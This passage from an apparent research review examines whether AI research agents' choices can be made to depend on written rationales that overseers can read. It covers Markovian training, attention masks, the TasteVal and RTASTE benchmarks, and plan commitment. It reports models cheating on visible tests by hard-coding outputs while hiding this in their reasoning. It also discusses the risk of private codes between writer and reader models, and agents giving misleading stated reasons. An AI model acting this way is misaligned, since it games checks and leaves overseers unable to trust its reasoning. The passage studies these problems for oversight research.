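Research choices would also suffer from missing information, and the loss could easily be larger. A CoS-E question is a single sentence, and removing it lowered performance by 5 to 12 points even with a human rationale, while a research agent may have weeks of logs. FRESH kept most of its accuracy on long reviews because they repeat their verdicts, but a log may record the overlap with the validation set only once. Telling the writer that the chooser will see only the rationale should help, as it probably did on E-SNLI.

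A strict word limit could make things worse. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examined rationales that models wrote when judging whether news was real or fake. Even among rationales that led to correct verdicts, only about 12.9% had enough support for the verdict in their four most useful steps, although people often need only a few key facts for such judgments. A model that spreads its support this thinly would have to learn to condense it before it could justify a decision in 200 words.

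Poor rationales should be less of a problem for current models. T5-Base had to learn to write rationales from fewer than 10,000 CoS-E examples, while a frontier model can already write a competent paragraph about learning rates. But the loss in performance would be harder to measure, because research choices rarely have known right answers.

Reducing the evidence to a few fixed entries loses useful detail. Gupta and colleagues also used a simple statistical formula to predict overdoses from a list of which features were present. It scored 0.621, while the best model with access to the text scored 0.831. In one report, a history of drug use turned out to mean marijuana in the person's teens and twenties, which the list can't convey. A research agent that reduces each experiment to a probability, a value and a cost would lose similar details unless the writer accounted for them in its estimates.

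The legibility penalty is the hardest loss to avoid. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) had a model label points in 20 small datasets and state the rule it was using. In four of them, most of its labels were right, but its stated rule would have put the class boundary in the wrong place. A chooser with only the rule would have done worse than the writer, and a longer rationale wouldn't necessarily have helped. The same could happen when a research agent recognises a promising training curve but gives the wrong reason for its judgement. Its developers could also show the chooser the curves, but then the choice could bypass the rationale again.

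## Training a model to answer from its own reasoning alone

The writers in those pipelines mostly learned by imitating explanations that people had written for readers who already had the question. Markovian training instead rewards a model for writing text from which a reader without the question can reach the right answer. Viteri and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 and published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It is named after Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state, because the reader's answer depends only on the reasoning text.

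This method adds training to a withheld-evidence design. The tasks are school problems, exam questions and sums, so the results are not direct evidence about choosing experiments.

### How the training works

One model is both the writer and the chooser. It reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a limit of 50 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the task. The software then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the reasoning alone.

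In one question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model must find the difference. Near the end of training, the model restates both facts, divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120 and concludes that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. The untrained model sets up the equation 10x = 120 and stops, which doesn't help a reader who can't see the question.

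The reward for a text is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}').$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own text $\text{text}'$ about the same question. If the frozen copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 given $\text{text}'$, and the model in training gives it 0.8, the reward is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

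The model picks its words one at a time, and ordinary training can't trace the reward back through those picks. Viteri and colleagues use a *policy gradient* instead. The model writes several texts for one question, and training makes the words of the better texts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bar{A}\,\ln u_\theta(\text{text} \mid \text{question}) - A + 0.1\, D_{\text{KL}}(u_\theta \,\|\, u').$$

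$A$ is the reward after subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the standard deviation, and $\bar{A}$ is the same number treated as a constant. $u_\theta$ and $u'$ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to a text. The first term trains the model as a writer. The second trains it as a reader, by raising the probability it gives to the right answer after reading the text. (Since every text for a question has the same frozen baseline, subtracting the average cancels the baseline, and the updates would be the same without it.)

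The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model writes text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. It keeps the reasoning close to normal language, which should discourage the model from developing a private code. Such a code is a risk because the writer and the reader train together, and joint training produced the codes that Jethani and colleagues described.

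When the answer is short, the penalty only weakly discourages the writer from using a code. Suppose the writer indicates which of eight experiments it means by choosing one of eight opening phrases that the original model would be equally likely to use. The divergence is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, so the penalty is 0.21. If the reader knows the code, the probability it gives the correct experiment rises from 1/8 to nearly 1, which raises the reward by about 2.08. Ignoring the rescaling of rewards, that increase is about ten times the penalty. A better protection is probably that the model can already write plain English when training starts but would have to find a code by trial and error.

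The length limit doesn't prevent a code either, except in one experiment, where the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 and has to predict the article's next 100. Its text is then too short to hold the target. The answer to a school problem, however, fits easily into 100 tokens.

### What removing the question costs

The fairest comparison in the paper is with a model that trains in the same way but can still see the question when it answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, in percent:

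| Test | Before training | Answers from the text alone | Question stays visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |
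| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | −3.6 |

The mean loss is 3.6 points, but the loss on MMLU is 13 points. The confidence intervals on MMLU and GSM8K are about ±2.5 points, so the losses on those two benchmarks are larger than sampling error. The other three differences could easily be noise.

In principle, removing the question need not lower scores, because the writer can see the question and could work out the answer and write it down for the reader to copy. The lower scores must therefore come at least partly from how well the training works, and other versions of the training did better on these two tests. Without the term that trains the model as a reader, the text-only model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, and a version labelled "Unnorm" scored 62.8% on MMLU. But neither version was better on every test, and choosing the best one for each test after seeing the scores would make the method look better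 than it is.

Training can also fail outright. With the text-only method, Qwen3, a four-billion-parameter model, scored 71.6% on GSM8K and 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, both higher than Llama, but only 0.5% on the sums.

The table may understate the loss compared with a model that reasons freely, because the model that keeps the question is also limited to 50 tokens of reasoning. That comparison is the relevant one for a research agent, which would otherwise choose freely and reason at any length. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured 86.2% on ARC-Challenge for the same Llama model with ordinary chain of thought and no extra training. Both trained models in the table score six or seven points lower, but this gap is only a rough guide because the two studies used different prompts and samples of questions.

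### Damaging the text

To test how much the answers depended on the reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged it before the model answered. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut the text from the front or back, at five levels of severity. Averaged over the five tests in the table, the text-only model lost 8.9 points more accuracy than the model that could see the question. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the sums, the text-only model lost 1.5 points less.

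Each figure is the difference between two losses, so a small figure doesn't mean that the text was unimportant. On the sums, both models lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced. Neither model can add 15 numbers without writing out steps, so both need the running totals in the text, even though one still has the numbers in its input. Access to the question makes the most difference when the model could have answered without reasoning.

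On GSM8K, cutting the end of the text caused more extra loss than cutting the start (10.5 points against 4.4), as one would expect if the answer comes last. On ARC-Challenge, cutting the start caused more extra loss (43.9 points against 6.9). This would fit texts that name the answer first and justify it afterwards, but also texts that open with the decisive fact, and one would have to read them to find out which they do.

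In the frog example, as in the named-pick variant from the worked example, the reader only has to copy the last number. If someone changed 108 to 96 and left the arithmetic alone, the answer might well change, but that would only show that the reader depends on the conclusion. Wang and colleagues chose not to train their models this way partly because they expected it to produce texts that just reveal the answer.

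### Giving the text to other models

Viteri and colleagues also tested whether other models could use the texts. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its texts raised the probability that Llama, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 assigned to the right answer. On the Wikipedia task, Mistral's texts became increasingly useful to Llama.

The other models' predictions improved along with Llama's, which is good evidence that the texts weren't just getting better at carrying a private code. Those models had never trained with the writer, so they wouldn't have known its code, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is far too weak to decipher a clever one. The texts could still carry hidden signals alongside their readable content, but the readable content accounted for at least some of the improvement.

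Transfer isn't evidence that the texts are complete, because it tests only the step from $R$ to $D$. Any model that reads "108 more pounds" will predict 108, whether the writer calculated the number or remembered it from a copy of the test. Similarly, other models, perhaps even GPT-2, would pick the web text after reading a good argument for it that leaves out the validation documents.

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it is fully faithful, acknowledging that the model may have determined the answer before it started writing. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

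### Hiding the question with a mask

Deleting the question means reprocessing the text from scratch. An *attention mask* takes less computation. A transformer produces each word using its internal states at earlier positions, and a mask can stop it from using the question's positions when it produces the answer.

Wang and colleagues do this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also train the models on examples that pair the same question with reasoning for a different answer, so that the model has to follow the reasoning. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 4.2% of the untrained Llama's answers. Training alone raised this to 7.8%, the mask alone to 61.0%, and both together to 63.6%. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.4%.

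However, information about the question can still reach the answer indirectly. The model had the question in view while it wrote the reasoning, so its internal states at the reasoning positions can contain information about the question that the words don't express. Wang and colleagues prove that the mask blocks the direct path from question to answer, and note that it doesn't remove this information. They count the information as part of the reasoning, but for a person who has only the words, it bypasses the reasoning they can read.

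They also tried deleting the question, which closes the gap by ensuring that the question can affect the answer only through the written reasoning. Accuracy was 93.8% on ARC-Easy and 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 94.4% and 86.8% for the mask, a small loss for that guarantee. Their combined faithfulness score was much worse with deletion, but part of that score is hard to interpret. When they changed the question and kept the reasoning, 20% of the answers on ARC-Easy changed even with the question deleted. Those changes must have come from something else, such as the answer options, which stayed visible, or random sampling.

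If too much is hidden, the model may also not know what it is being asked to do. On true-or-false questions, accuracy was 71.4% when the whole question was masked, including the statement to be judged, and 76.6% when a fifth of the question stayed visible. A model choosing between experiments has the same problem if it sees only shuffled labels for them.

### When the words and the internal states disagree

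*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) shows how much a text can differ from the information behind it. Its models read a problem, write an explanation and then make a short claim that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid or how fast a piece of code runs. During training, a simple classifier predicts the program's result from the model's internal states at the explanation, and the model's loss includes the classifier's error. Some versions also have a mask that lets the model use only the explanation when making the claim.

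They test the models with a series of increasingly demanding questions, and end by reading the explanations.

| Question | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | The model can do the task | The explanation may play no part |
| Can the classifier find the verdict in the explanation's internal states? | The information is there | The claim may not use it |
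| Does the classifier follow a different explanation when the experimenters swap one in? | It reads this part of the text | It may rely on stock phrases |
| Does the classifier fail with shuffled labels or the wrong part of the text? | It isn't just memorising | This isn't enough alone |
| Does replacing those internal states change the claim? | The states influence the claim | The words may say something else |
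| Does the explanation describe the problem? | The words match the claim | The model may have had other reasons |

In an artificial task with eight possible answers, a model trained without the classifier made only correct claims, but the classifier found the right answer in the model's explanation less than 10% of the time. Extra training with the classifier raised this to 100%. Replacing the internal states early in the network then changed 73% to 89% of the model's claims, compared with 31% without the extra training.

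The most striking failure was on the last question. In the code task, the classifier recovered 98.6% of the verdicts from the explanations. One model correctly claimed that a standard sorting program's running time grows with the square of the list's length, but explained that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

The wrong explanation is less surprising given that Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. In the version where claims could draw only on the explanation, the classifier still recovered every verdict, and 80% of the claims were right. The explanations described other programs, so the information most likely reached the claims through the models' internal states, a route that Wang and colleagues' mask also leaves open. The evidence isn't strong, because the models were very small, a manual review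 of 20 outputs found correct claims in only seven, and the researchers later discovered that their software had garbled the text in this run. But it suggests why a rationale-first design should pass the chooser words in a fresh call, and never the writer's internal states.

### Blocking the shortcut only during training

A mask can also shape what a model learns when it is applied only during the training update, not while the model answers. Jia and colleagues let their models generate responses and receive rewards as usual, but in some versions they blocked the answer's access to the prompt during the update that followed. In another version, CoT Gradient, only the reasoning positions contribute directly to the update.

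One task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Nearly all their solutions eventually passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the table in their reasoning and wrote about bugs instead. With CoT Gradient, they still cheated but nearly always revealed the table in their reasoning.

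This comes closer to completeness than anything in Markovian training, but it may depend on the type of shortcut. To cheat on the tests, a model has to produce the table, so drafting the answer in its reasoning exposes the cheating. In a second task, the model did arithmetic with a hint from a supposed professor. Its reasoning counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, which was also the answer the model was about to give. An agent that picks the web text because of the validation documents only has to produce the words "web text", so it could draft that answer in its reasoning without mentioning the validation documents.

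### From short questions to research choices

Apart from a few side tests, all of these experiments use models with at most 12 billion parameters, and most use questions that fit in a paragraph, far shorter than a research agent's logs. Jia and colleagues say they haven't tested larger models or long agentic tasks. Two of their masks already needed too many computing resources for a model with seven billion parameters on maths problems with long answers, because the resources needed grow with the square of the text's length.

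A larger obstacle is that Markovian training needs the right answers to calculate its reward, and it needs many of them. The frog example comes from batch 1,980 of a training run that used one question per batch. If each question were a research choice that took one eight-hour experiment to score, reaching that batch would take 15,840 GPU hours, or almost two years on the agent's single GPU. Scoring several picks for each question would take longer. Records of old experiments could replace some of the new runs, but they rarely include results for every option.

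One way around this is to have the reader predict results instead of picking an experiment. Viteri and colleagues suggest something similar for a system that guards a diamond and can predict what its camera will record. They would train it to write messages that help a person predict the next images. A research agent could likewise write about an experiment before running it, and earn a reward if a reader given only that text assigns a high probability to the actual score. Every experiment would then provide a correct answer to check the prediction against, even if it wasn't the best one to run.

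This would even give the writer a reason to mention the validation documents. Suppose new web text normally adds one point to the score, but this collection will add three because it overlaps with the validation set. A reader told about the overlap will predict the gain better than one told only that the collection covers recent topics. But the writer could earn the same reward by writing "expect a gain of three points" without saying why.

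## A benchmark in which one agent describes experiments and another runs them

Markovian training uses sums and exam questions whose answers a program can check in seconds. TasteVal, the benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, uses machine-learning research problems that take days of computing. They separated the Researcher, which describes experiments, from the Coder, which runs them, so that a model's coding skill wouldn't affect its score. They measured how much this separation reduces research performance, although they weren't studying rationales.

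One of the eight tasks resembles the choice about web text. The agent selects 500 million tokens of training data from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, from German to Zulu. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The contaminated web collection couldn't appear in this task, because no validation document closely matches anything in the pool.

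### From description to report

In the published example, the Researcher first asks for a baseline in which each language gets an equal share of the tokens. It instructs the Coder to take whole documents in their original order, to repeat the Zulu and Basque pages from the beginning when they run out, and to leave every training setting at its default. It also lists the figures it wants back.

A monitor, a call to Claude Opus 4.8, reads each description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that contain code, dictate where files go, would reveal test data, or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Researcher receives the monitor's explanation and can try again without losing GPU time. On 30 descriptions from early runs, the monitor's decisions all matched Jaffe and Sherburn's labels.

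The Coder, also Opus 4.8, then writes and runs the code. It may not change a setting to make the experiment feasible or fill in an important gap. If either is necessary, it marks the experiment as failed and explains the problem. Its report gives the results without interpretation or advice. The Researcher can watch the training curves during the run and cancel it, but never sees the code. After reading the report, the Researcher decides what to run next.

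A description therefore has to include enough detail to run the experiment, but it doesn't have to include everything needed to choose it. The monitor rejected about 12% of the experiments proposed in the best human runs, compared with about 2% for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model. Three quarters of all rejections of human proposals were for leaving too much out. Writing these descriptions takes practice, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten GPU hours than in their first ten.

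### Twenty hours against forty

Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. If the Researcher takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the human expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. The expert is whichever of the 24 human participants made the best attempt at that task.

Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, including GPU time at $2.50 an hour, while an expert's run costs $9,123, mostly salary.

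### One agent or two

The Researcher sees only part of how its experiments run, which might limit its performance. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn gave both jobs to a single agent, which wrote and ran its own code and read its own logs. They ran Opus 4.8 this way six times on each task, with the same GPU and time budgets as before.

| | Researcher and Coder | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80) |
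| Cost of model calls per run | $190 | $101 |
| Reasoning effort | maximum for the Researcher, high for the Coder | maximum |
| Monitoring | before each experiment | after the run |

The ratio of the two multipliers is 1.05, slightly in favour of the split, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67. Across that range, the split agent achieves in 40 hours what the single agent would achieve in about 28 to 67 hours. Frontier models' multipliers have lately doubled every three months, so the loss at the bottom of the range would equal about seven weeks of progress. The results make it unlikely that the split halves an agent's efficiency, but they don't rule out a loss of a quarter.

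The single agent worked at maximum reasoning effort and the split agent's Coder did not, which gave the single agent an advantage if more effort produces better code. But the monitor may have helped the split agent by catching vague descriptions before they wasted GPU time. The single agent had no monitor while it worked, and a later audit found that its scored submission broke the task's rules in one of the 48 runs.

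The single agent did about three times as many training runs as the two-agent setup but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to fit its choices to noise in the validation score, keeping changes that had helped only by chance. Having to write a full description and wait for a report may discourage an agent from trying one more small tweak. If so, splitting the work makes the research slower but more disciplined, and these effects could roughly cancel out in the average score.

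The split agent's model calls cost $89 (88%) more, which is less than an expert earns in an hour. If both agents use all 40 GPU hours, each also spends $100 on GPU time, and the difference in total cost falls to about 44%. Some of the extra cost is probably avoidable, because in early tests a small change that made better use of stored prompts cut the Researcher's costs about fivefold without affecting its performance.

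The tasks themselves may have kept the performance loss from the split small. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final submissions by originality, and it labeled none as having a component new to the literature. Most tuned or combined published methods. A published method usually has a name, so the Researcher can specify it in a few words, while a new idea could take pages to describe and the description might leave something out.

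Every task also has a fast and reliable score, so a short report contains most of what the Researcher needs. Four tasks have a harder version that withholds the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Nobody has compared one agent with two on the harder versions, where access to the raw logs might matter more.

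### Thinking between experiments

In another variant, the Researcher had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient in this variant as at maximum effort in the ordinary setup (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18). The variant cost 53% more in total. In the transcripts, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment.

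The gain could have come from these written commitments, from the model thinking far more, or from its much wider literature search. A prediction makes a disappointing result harder to explain away, and a good stopping criterion saves GPU time. But extra thinking seems to help even without special instructions, since Opus 5.0's multiplier on all eight tasks in the ordinary setup rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Isolating the effect of written plans would require comparing two groups of agents that generate equally many tokens, with only one group writing predictions and criteria. The confidence interval also includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

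Nothing forced the Researcher to follow its stopping criteria. If the software had read each criterion and cancelled the experiment whenever the training curve met it, the written criteria would have determined the choice to stop. That would be a small rationale-first design, though like the fixed formula for choosing experiments, it would use the numbers but not the reasons for them.

### What the description doesn't control

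In TasteVal, the written description constrains how an experiment is run but not which experiment is chosen, because the Researcher chooses before writing the description. The Researcher's instructions say that a description covers "what to run and why", but the monitor's grounds for rejection don't include a missing reason. The only reason given in the published example is that the baseline will "anchor the effect of selection".

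Someone could test the two parts of that description separately. If they replaced the equal shares with shares proportional to each language's page count, the Coder would build a different dataset. If they deleted the remark about anchoring, the Coder would presumably build the same dataset as before, because the remark gives a reason for the choice and doesn't change the instructions.

The Researcher can also give inaccurate reasons for its choices. It is allowed to read the validation documents, so it could choose a filter because it favours pages resembling them, and call it a quality filter. The Researcher would have to explain how the filter works, but not why it chose that filter.

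Having the monitor reject descriptions that give no reason would be easy, but it wouldn't stop the Researcher from picking an experiment first and adding a reason afterwards. For the choice to depend on the text, a reader without the Researcher's context would have to rank the descriptions and pick one.

### What frequent replanning does to the cost of commitment

Each description commits the Researcher to a single experiment. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 in a run, so the average experiment used about 1.7 GPU hours. After a bad choice, the Researcher loses roughly that much GPU time, reads the report and changes course. An agent that had to commit to all 24 experiments in advance would probably do much worse. The similar scores of the split and single agents are therefore weak evidence about how much a longer binding plan would lower performance.

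Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a simple model of that cost. When something goes wrong, an agent can patch its plan or write a new one, with payoffs

$$U_{\text{patch}} = V - \Delta - c_R - \sigma D_R, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = V - c_P - \sigma D_P.$$

$V$ is the value of the best new plan, and $\Delta$ is how much less the patched plan is worth. $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of patching and replanning, while $D_R$ and $D_P$ measure how much each changes the old plan. $\sigma$ is the cost that each unit of change imposes on people or agents relying on the old plan.

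Suppose a research agent has five experiments left in its plan when a result surprises it. It can write a new plan, which is worth 10 points and replaces all five experiments, or patch the old one, which is worth 9 points and replaces two. Writing the new plan takes 0.3 points off its value, and patching takes off 0.1. If each replaced experiment also loses $\sigma$ points for someone relying on the old plan, the new plan's payoff is $9.7 - 5\sigma$ and the patched plan's is $8.9 - 2\sigma$. The agent should write a new plan if nobody relies on the old one, and patch only if $\sigma$ is more than about 0.27.

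Language models are making $c_P$ very small. Tewari proves that if a new plan costs nothing to make, an agent should stick to its old one only for the sake of those relying on it. Nobody depends on the Researcher's next five experiments, because the Coder works on one at a time. But if a person had read and approved all five, they would have to read and approve the replacements too. Frequent replanning thus spares the agent most of the harm of a bad plan, but an overseer either has more to read or is left with an approved plan that no longer describes what will run.

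How much the agent has to recheck after a failure also depends on how the experiments are connected. If each of the five experiments builds on the one before and one fails at random, the agent has to recheck three on average, including the failed one. If the five are independent, it has to recheck only the one that failed. Experiments in research plans often build on each other, so the plans can go out of date quickly. Tewari checked these results numerically, but the model hasn't been tested on research agents.

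Experiments on other kinds of agents have had mixed results. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that follow a fixed plan with agents that revise it after each step, using three models on simulated household, web and programming tasks. Revising worked better in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain from revising was 11 percentage points and the largest loss was 8.

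In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found that planning at intervals beat both planning before every move and never planning in two simulated environments. They suggest that an agent that replans constantly keeps changing direction. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a 14.96% drop in success when an agent in a different environment updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But that agent had trained with updates at every step, so it had little practice in using an older plan. An agent also learns far less from a single move in these environments than from a training run, so replanning after every experiment is closer to planning at intervals than to planning before every move.

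*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a poor plan can be worse than none. Agents sometimes avoid the harm of a poor plan by not following it. When Oota and colleagues gave an ordinary agent a plan as text, the agent carried out the steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. This measure is rough, because the program that checked the order agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other. TasteVal's Coder has much less freedom to depart from its plan, because it has one experiment to run and instructions not to change it.

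The Researcher can still commit itself for longer by putting more into each description. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, cancelling 0.6 experiments per run compared with 5.4 in the best human runs. If every experiment needs a long rationale as well as a description, an agent has another reason to bundle training runs, and each poor choice will then use up more of its budget before it can reconsider.

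## Choosing experiments from their written descriptions alone

TasteVal's Researcher chooses each experiment before describing it, so its scores can't show whether someone who had only the descriptions would have made equally good choices. Kanke's RTASTE, from October 2026, comes closest to testing this.

Kanke gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of separate instances. Each time, it read the code, searched the literature and proposed five experiments, each small enough to run in 45 minutes on one GPU. It then wrote a registration for each experiment, with its hypothesis, method and threshold, before estimating the probability that each result would pass and ranking the five by how worth pursuing they were.

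A fresh copy of the same model made the same forecasts and ranking from the paper and the five registrations. It couldn't search, and it didn't see the code or the agent's reasoning and forecasts. The executor then attempted all 415 experiments. (One of the 84 combinations of model, paper and working method, which Kanke calls conditions, produced no proposals because the provider refused the requests.)

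The fresh copy acts as the chooser in a rationale-first design, but it still sees the paper, so the design withholds only part of the evidence. The registrations aren't quite rationales either. Each explains what its experiment would add to earlier work, but registrations aren't allowed to mention the other four experiments, so they can't include reasons for preferring one over another. The study can therefore show how much research performance is lost by choosing from text, but not whether the choice depends on the reasons in the text.

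### Forecasting from the registrations

Kanke measures the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

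| Model that proposed the experiments | Agent | Fresh copy | Average forecast of all six models as readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.187 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.188 |
| All | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.179 |

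The agents' forecasts were not measurably better than the fresh copies'. The difference was −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.009), and the fresh copy did slightly better for three of the six models.

Forecasting the pass rate from the other six papers for every experiment would score 0.240. The agents did 0.048 better, and the fresh copies kept about seven eighths of that improvement, or a little over half at the unfavourable end of the interval.

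The fresh copies may have done well partly because the registrations contain the thresholds, and whether a result passes depends heavily on the threshold the agent sets. On one paper, four conditions tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Kanke's reviewers, also models, judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the conditions required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

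GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set a stricter test, in which one end of a confidence interval had to pass the threshold. Among experiments the auditors judged sound, results passed 22% of these stricter tests and 45% of the tests with a plain threshold. A reader can use this pattern to forecast results better without knowing which experiments are worth running.

The average forecast of all six models was better than the agents' own forecasts, and most of that improvement came from experiments by GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models. A stronger model can evidently compensate for seeing less than the writer when it chooses experiments.

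### Picking the best of five

To judge the rankings, Kanke showed the results to three auditor models, which ranked each set of five experiments by research value. The agent's first choice was the auditors' top-ranked experiment in 38% of conditions, compared with 20% for a random pick. The fresh copy's first choice matched theirs about as often, and there is no evidence that the agent chose better.

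Based on these figures, letting a reader of the registrations choose the experiment would reduce research performance only slightly. But that may be because the agent's own judgement added little, and performance might fall more for an agent with better judgement. This agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment it had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

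The fresh copies also had unusually complete texts, because each registration had to contain enough detail for a separate engineer model to build the experiment. Kanke acknowledges that this design requirement may account for part of the forecasting result. A 200-word rationale would omit most of that detail.

The agent had also already made the biggest choice, which was what five experiments to propose. Everything it had learned from the code and the literature could influence that list, and the fresh copy benefited from it.

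About half of the conditions used a team of four instances of the model. Two drafted experiments, a third criticised them, and a fourth, the lead, chose five, made the forecasts and ranked the experiments. The lead relied mostly on what the others had written, since it had no tools and had not read the code or searched the literature. Any advantage from first-hand knowledge should therefore appear mainly in the single researchers, but the overall figures average over teams and single researchers.

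The agents also knew that their rankings wouldn't affect which experiments ran, and they might have thought harder if the rankings had counted. The team leads, by contrast, decided which drafts became experiments. Out of five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single researchers did (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 1.52), so choosing from written drafts did no visible harm. However, a lead could start with up to ten drafts and rewrite them, and a team cost $23.93 per paper, compared with $15.31 for a single researcher.

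All the labels came from models too, and two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed experiments. When Kanke planted defects in copies of ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and flagged none of the originals. This suggests they can spot broken experiments, but judging which of five working experiments is the most valuable is harder, and the auditors agreed only moderately about research value.

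Human labels would have problems too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals. It had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only strongly confident judgements, but still estimated agreement at 77%. According to Kanke, automated judges reproduced those preferences little better than chance. A fresh copy that matches the auditors' taste may therefore not match an experienced researcher's.

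The scoring may even miss a drawback of choosing from text. Kanke's reviewers identified experiments that went beyond the paper in ways few researchers would think of. On average, readers chose one of these first less often than chance, while the agent did so about as often as chance. Choosing from text alone could therefore push research towards obvious next steps. The auditors' scores wouldn't reflect this, because the auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher.

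### What the order of the list gives away

In 47% of conditions, the agents' first choice was the experiment they had written first, compared with 20% expected by chance. The readers ranked that experiment first in 39% of conditions, averaged over the six models.

Agents tend to write down the obvious experiments first. For each paper, Kanke had all six models list follow-up experiments when given only the paper. Of the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% appeared on one of those lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. On one paper, the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix in all eight of their conditions.

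An experiment's position in the list therefore reveals something about the agent's preference. Identifying one favourite among five takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If the favourite is listed first 47% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other four, the order gives a reader about 0.26 of those bits, a small amount that no stated reason accounts for.

The readers' 39% could have two causes. Readers who see the experiments in the order they were written may favour whichever comes first. They may also share the agents' preference for obvious experiments, which would lead them to pick the first-written one more often than chance. Shuffling the options removes the effect of position but not the shared preference.

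In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and had a model introduce one methodological flaw into a copy of each. Models then had to say whether the original or the flawed copy was sounder. They judged each pair in both orders, which separates the effect of order from the effect of the text. The designs are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes only 2% of the text.

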